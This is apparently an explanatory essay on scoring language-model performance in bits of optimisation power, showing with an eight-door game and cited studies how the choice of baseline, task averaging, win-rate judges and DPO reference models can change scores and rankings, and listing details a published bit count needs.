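The door game avoids grading mistakes because its software determines whether door 7 opened. Whole-reply studies often use another language model as the grader, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. Importance sampling can make the problem worse, since a proposal designed to produce accepted replies may concentrate on replies that the grader wrongly accepts. People can check some of the accepted replies by hand. If 100 of 10,000 baseline replies pass but all 100 are actually failures, the evaluator has observed no successes and is back to a lower bound of 11.7 bits.

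### Averaging over tasks

Suppose a baseline succeeds with probability 1/2 on one task and 2⁻²⁰ on another. The average success rate is almost exactly 1/4, which gives a score of about 2 bits, whereas averaging the two tasks' scores of 1 bit and 20 bits gives 10.5 bits.

Both calculations are correct but measure different things. The log of the mean is the score for succeeding at one task drawn at random. The mean of the logs is half the score for succeeding at both tasks in separate attempts, which has a baseline probability of 2⁻²¹. If the harder task's probability fell to 2⁻⁴⁰, the log of the mean would still give 2 bits, but the mean of the logs would rise to 20.5 bits. At a probability of zero, the mean of the logs would be infinite.

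Real success rates can be this uneven. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues analysed repeated attempts by Pythia language models at 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to make other models comply with 159 harmful requests. On any single task, the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − b)ᵏ, shrinks exponentially with k. But for most of the models, the negative logarithm of the average success rate across tasks fell much more slowly, as a power of k.

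They trace the difference to a heavy tail of very hard tasks. If the negative logarithm falls as k⁻ᶜ, then under mild assumptions the density of tasks with a success rate b near zero must be proportional to bᶜ⁻¹. When c is less than 1, this density grows without limit as b approaches zero. Llama 3 8B had no such tail, because every harmful request succeeded within the permitted attempts. Its average success rate did not follow a power law.

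Suppose c is 0.3 and the density has this form from 0 to 1. The log of the mean is then 2.1 bits and the mean of the logs is 4.8. About 6% of tasks have a success rate below 10⁻⁴, so 10,000 attempts at one of them will often produce no success. These tasks contribute almost nothing to the average success rate but about a quarter of the average score.

Schaeffer and colleagues handle tasks with no observed successes by fitting a curve to the distribution of success rates across tasks. They don't know the success rates of these tasks, but they know how many such tasks there are, so they choose a curve that puts the same share of tasks below the smallest rate they could measure. An evaluator can then calculate a finite mean of the log success rates, but the contribution of the hardest tasks depends on the assumed shape of the curve's tail. Another curve could fit the observed successes equally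 well and give a different average score.

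## Can the choice of baseline change which system scores higher?

In the eight-door game, a system can get very different scores for the same replies. The table lists the main scores for opening door 7 and which part of the system's performance each one measures.

| Baseline | Score for opening door 7 | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random replies of up to 200 tokens | 42.2 bits | Writing language instead of noise, knowing the commands and picking the right door |
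| Same model, empty prompt | 29.9 bits | The effect of the whole prompt |
| Same model, told to keep door 7 shut | 7.6 bits | The effect of switching between opposite instructions |
| The system's own pretrained model | 5.64 bits | The effect of further training |
| Eight commands and "no command", equally likely | 3.17 bits | Giving a command and picking the right door |
| Same model, goal deleted from the prompt | 3.1 bits | The effect of the instruction to open door 7 |
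| Eight commands, equally likely | 3 bits | Picking the right door |
| Same model, door drawn by a program | 3 bits | Following the instruction, without any fixed preference for door 7 |
| A smaller model with the same further training | 1.74 bits | The effect of size |
| Last year's version of the system | 0.32 bits | A year of changes to size, data and training |
| The system's own replies to the same prompt | 0.15 bits | How unusual a success is for this system |
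| People asked to play the game | 0.014 bits | Doing better than people usually do |

If two systems share a baseline, none of these choices can change which one scores higher in this game. The expected score is the success rate multiplied by log₂(1/b), so a system with a 90% success rate scores twice as much as one with a 45% success rate in every row. Even a badly wrong estimate of b changes both scores by the same factor. The order can change only if there are more than two ranks of outcome, several tasks, or a separate baseline for each system.

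### When the order cannot change

If outcome x ranks at least as high as outcome y, x scores at least as high as y under any baseline. This is because every outcome at least as good as x is also at least as good as y, so the tail probability of x can't be larger than that of y. The scores may tie, however. If door 7 is best, door 6 is second best and the baseline never opens door 6, then opening either door gets the same score.

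A similar result holds for averages. One system's outcomes stochastically dominate another's if, for every level of success, the first system is at least as likely to reach that level or a higher one. Number the ranks from 1 (worst) to k (best). Let sᵢ be the score for rank i, and Qᵢ the probability that a system reaches rank i or higher. The worst rank scores zero, so

expected optimisation power = s₂Q₂ + (s₃ − s₂)Q₃ + … + (sₖ − sₖ₋₁)Qₖ.

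A run that ends at rank 3, for example, contributes s₂ and then s₃ − s₂, which add up to s₃. The baseline determines the steps between scores, none of which can be negative, and the system determines the Qs. A dominant system, whose Q is at least as large as the other system's at every rank, therefore never has lower expected optimisation power under a shared baseline.

If neither system dominates, each scores higher under some baselines. Suppose the first system is more likely to reach rank 2 and the second is more likely to reach rank 5. If the baseline rarely gets past rank 1, the step to rank 2 is large, and the first system scores higher if the other steps are small enough. A baseline that often reaches rank 4 but almost never rank 5 makes the step to rank 5 large, so the second system can score higher.

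### A steady system and an erratic one

In a version of the door game with three ranks, door 7 is best, door 6 is second best and anything else is worst. System A always opens door 6. System B opens door 7 half the time and otherwise opens nothing.

Suppose the baseline opens door 7 once in 1,024 replies and door 6 in just under half of them. From the worst outcome to the best, the tail probabilities are 1, 1/2 and 1/1,024, so the scores are 0, 1 and 10 bits. System A gets 1 bit every time, while system B averages 5. Now suppose the baseline opens doors 6 and 7 once each in 32 replies. The tail probabilities are 1, 1/16 and 1/32, so the scores are 0, 4 and 5 bits. System A now gets 4 bits every time, while system B averages 2.5.

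| Baseline | Score for door 6 | Score for door 7 | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often opens door 6, rarely door 7 | 1 bit | 10 bits | 1 bit | 5 bits |
| Opens each of the two doors once in 32 replies | 4 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Eight commands, equally likely | 2 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Random replies of up to 200 tokens | 41.2 bits | 42.2 bits | 41.2 bits | 21.1 bits |

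System A leads whenever the second-best outcome scores more than half as much as the best. With random strings as the baseline, it leads easily, because most of the bits come from simply producing a valid command.

The same reversal can happen with stories. One writer always produces a story that barely ranks in the better half of human stories. Another produces a story in the best thousandth half the time and gibberish the other half. Against random strings, the steady writer averages about 2,584 bits per 200-token story and the erratic one about 1,297. Against human writers, the steady writer averages 1 bit and the erratic one about 5. Reliability therefore raises the score more than occasional excellence does when the baseline rarely writes anything readable, and less when the baseline is nearly always competent.

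Combining tasks can also reverse the ranking. Suppose system C passes one task 90% of the time and another 10%, while system D passes them 50% and 40% of the time. If the baseline's success rates are 1/2 and 1/1,024, C totals 1.9 bits and D totals 4.5. If the baseline's rates are 1/16 and 1/4, C totals 3.8 bits and D totals 2.8. The task on which the baseline succeeds less often gets more weight, so choosing a baseline also sets the tasks' relative importance. A system that passes every task at least as often as another can't fall behind it this way.

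### Would utilities prevent these reversals?

We need a utility function, not just a preference ordering, to judge whether a guaranteed second-best result is better than an even chance of the best and the worst. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely under the baseline. System A always achieves the second-best outcome, while system B has an even chance of the best and the worst. A has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but scores 0.58 bits against B's 0.79.

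*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include utilities by measuring each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome. The score then depends on what fraction of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The reversal remains, since A would score 0 bits and B 0.40.

This measure's scores also depend on imaginary outcomes that have zero probability. As the utility of such an outcome becomes more negative, the differences in utility between the real outcomes matter less, and the score approaches ordinary optimisation power. The post gives this dependence as another reason to reject the measure, but it incorrectly claims that the scores could become arbitrarily low.

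Another proposal scores a system by the smallest KL divergence between the baseline and any distribution over outcomes whose expected utility is at least as high as the system's. Among systems that do better than a shared baseline, higher expected utility then always means a higher score, whichever baseline is used. In the example, B scores zero because its expected utility is below the baseline's 2.33. However, this measure applies to a whole distribution of outcomes, so it can't be split into scores for individual runs.

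Not everyone wants outcomes with higher utility to score higher. One critic imagined someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or commit a robbery and get away with it. If the job pays more, it has higher utility, but the robbery may be much harder. Whether the robbery should score higher depends on whether we want to measure how difficult a result was to achieve or how useful it was.

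### Separate baselines

The ranking can change even in a pass-or-fail task if each system has its own baseline. Suppose one model succeeds 90% of the time and its pretrained version 45% of the time. Its expected score is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.45) = 1.04 bits. A second model succeeds 50% of the time and its pretrained version 1% of the time, so it scores 0.5 × log₂ 100 = 3.32 bits. If both use the 1% baseline, the first model scores higher, with 5.98 bits to the second's 3.32.

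The separate scores are a valid comparison of how much further training changed each model, but even that comparison depends on the scale. The models' success rates rose by similar amounts, 45 and 49 percentage points. The second model scores more bits because its success rate rose fiftyfold, while the first's only doubled. However, the first model's failure rate fell by a larger proportion, from 55% to 10%, compared with 99% to 50% for the second.

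Separate baselines can also lower a system's score when the system has improved. If a developer's pretrained model improves from 1% to 45% between two releases and the finished product improves from 50% to 90%, the reported score falls from 3.32 bits to 1.04.

There is a good argument for giving systems with different options separate baselines. Locking a person in a prison cell limits what they can do but doesn't make them less intelligent. One suggestion is therefore to compare a person's choice with the others open to them. This could avoid penalising a language model whose software lacks some commands. But it is hard to decide which limits to excuse. We wouldn't count paralysis caused by nerve damage in an arm against a person's ability to choose well, but paralysis caused by brain damage is a less clear case, because the damaged part might belong to the system we are trying to measure.

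Everitt and colleagues adjust for ability at the other end of the scale, by comparing each model with the best result its abilities would allow. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but when they also had to plan the arrangement as part of a larger task, they did no better than the other models. They scored lower on goal-directedness than the other models despite similar results, because they left more of their ability unused.

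### Comparing models of different sizes

Larger pretrained models usually succeed more often, so scoring every model against its own pretrained version tends to set the highest baseline for the largest model. The table illustrates this with invented success rates.

| Model | Success before further training | Success after | Score against its own pretrained version | Score against the small pretrained model | Score against the large pretrained model |
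|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 30% | 1.99 bits | 1.99 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Medium | 10% | 55% | 1.83 bits | 3.65 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Large | 50% | 90% | 0.90 bits | 5.98 bits | 0.90 bits |

Both fixed baselines rank the models by their final success rates. Using each model's own baseline reverses that ranking, because further training multiplied the small model's success rate by 30 and the large model's by only 1.8. A developer deciding which product to release needs a fixed baseline, but each model's own baseline is the one to use when studying how training affects models of different sizes.

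Best-of-n sampling is an extreme case. If no two replies tie, the best of 16 scores 4.88 bits on average against a baseline of single replies from the same model, whatever the model's size. The score measures only the selection, so it can't be used to compare the quality of different models' replies.

Final quality and improvement can also differ in real models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes optimising two language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same reward model, which scores replies as a stand-in for human judgement. A separate "gold" reward model measured the quality of the results. The larger model gained less between its starting score and its peak. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) also suggests that larger models benefit less from such optimisation when they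 are much larger than the reward model. The larger models did not necessarily end up worse in either case.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) instead puts models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on one scale, using Elo ratings calculated from pairwise comparisons. When the reward model gave its verdicts without reasoning first, larger models reached higher ratings throughout this range. When it did reason first, the 8-billion-parameter model still had the highest peak, but reached it at around step 130 of training, compared with step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The comparison between sizes therefore also depends on when in training it is made. The paper cautions that a learned judge produced these ratings, so they aren't independent evidence that people would prefer the larger models' replies.

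### Do rankings change in practice?

No published study seems to have scored the same free-text outputs in bits of optimisation power under more than one baseline. The closest evidence comes from win rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a system's reply to the baseline's.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ranked 20 models on their existing replies to a standard set of instructions, using each model in turn as the baseline and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings, and on average 61% kept the same place between any two rankings. These figures count a change of one place the same as a larger change, so they don't show how far models moved.

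In one example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each had a 50% win rate against the other, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of the time against Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won 68%. Xu and colleagues attribute the unstable rankings to non-transitive judgments, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo made such judgments on 4% to 8% of the instructions, depending on which three models it compared.

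But replacing the judge with a perfectly consistent one would not guarantee a stable ranking, because rankings by win rate can still change with the baseline. Suppose a tie counts as half a win and, as before, system A always gets the middle outcome while system B gets the best or the worst with equal chance. Against a baseline that gets the middle or the worst equally often, A's win rate is 75% and B's is 62.5%. If the baseline instead gets the middle or the best equally often, A's win rate falls to 25% and B's to 37.5%, so B now ranks higher.

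In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) took replies from 22 models to 750 prompts and compared the ranking from each baseline with one based on all possible pairs of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation ranged from 0.818 with o3 as the baseline to 0.957 with Gemma 3 27B. If there are no ties, about 21 of the 231 pairs of models were in the reverse order with o3, and about 5 with Gemma. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that choosing a baseline mattered about as much as choosing a judge.

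The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. o3's replies beat those of every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so using o3 as the baseline on those prompts reveals little about how the other models compare. A very strong baseline causes a similar problem for optimisation power, because all the tail probabilities are near 1 and all the scores are near zero. With a very weak baseline, exact tail probabilities could still separate the systems. But if every system beats every sampled baseline reply, direct sampling gives them all the same lower bound.

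Win rates are still imperfect evidence about bits. Under the first three-rank baseline, where B scored 5 bits to A's 1, A has the higher win rate, 75% against 62%. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so going from beating 99% of the baseline's replies to beating 99.9% raises it by only 0.9 percentage points, although it adds 3.3 bits.

### Scoring the same text with and without a reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) offers a comparison closer to bits. It trains a language model π on pairs of better and worse replies. The trained model can then score any reply y by log₂[π(y)/π₀(y)], up to a constant factor, where π₀ is a reference model, usually the model before this training. KL divergence averages this same log-ratio.

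Leaving out the reference model can change which reply scores higher. Suppose the trained model gives a correct reply a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and a wrong one 2⁻³⁸. Without a reference model, the wrong reply scores higher. With a reference model that gives the correct reply 2⁻⁴⁵ and the wrong one 2⁻³⁷, the correct reply scores 5 bits and the wrong one −1.

*RM-Bench* (2024) gives results for four DPO models on the same pairs of correct and incorrect replies, with and without their reference model. Accuracy was the share of pairs in which the correct reply scored higher. Without the reference, accuracy was 47.8% for a model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena and 44.6% for one trained on the Nectar dataset. With the reference, it was 57.5% for the Chatbot Arena model and 58.8% for the Nectar model. Changing only the baseline reversed their order, although the lead was small both times and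 the systems were judging text instead of writing it.

The reference doesn't always matter this much. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) points out that omitting the reference is equivalent to using a uniform one, because a constant cancels when comparing replies. In its tests of best-of-n sampling, removing the reference from training or scoring did not consistently worsen the results. The paper suggests that its reference, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could already distinguish good reasoning steps from bad ones.

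### What a published bit count must state

Readers need seven details to interpret a bit count or compare it with another. The table shows how each can change the score for the same success in the door game.

| Detail | Example of two choices | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Open door 7, or open any door, with eight equally likely commands | 3 or 0 bits |
| Grouping | Eight commands, or "door 7" and "anything else" | 3 or 1 bits |
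| Baseline | The pretrained model, or last year's version | 5.64 or 0.32 bits |
| Prompt | A neutral description of the doors, or one that favours door 7 | 3.1 or 1.3 bits |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1 or 0.5, with a single likely alternative | 5.6 or 11.2 bits |
| Length limit | Random replies of 3 tokens, or of up to 200 | 49.8 or 42.2 bits |
| Estimator | Direct sampling, or importance sampling from a system that always gives the bare command | About 5.64 or 8.64 bits |

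If there are more than two ranks, the goal must include the full preference ordering. The estimator needs a sample size and an error range. A score based on no observed successes should appear as a lower bound. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also recommend reporting how often comparisons with the baseline distinguish between systems.

For example, a developer could report that opening door 7 scores 5.64 bits, give or take 0.2, when replies are grouped by their first command and scored pass or fail. The baseline is the system's pretrained model with the same prompt, a temperature of 1, no discarded tokens and a limit of 200 tokens. The estimate comes from directly sampling 10,000 replies, of which 200 succeeded.

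Developers should name a baseline that others can run. *RewardBench* (2024), a comparison of reward models, included DPO models only when their reference model was available. Developers should also publish how often the system reached each rank on each task. Anyone with another baseline could then estimate that baseline's tail probabilities and recalculate the expected score without rerunning the system.
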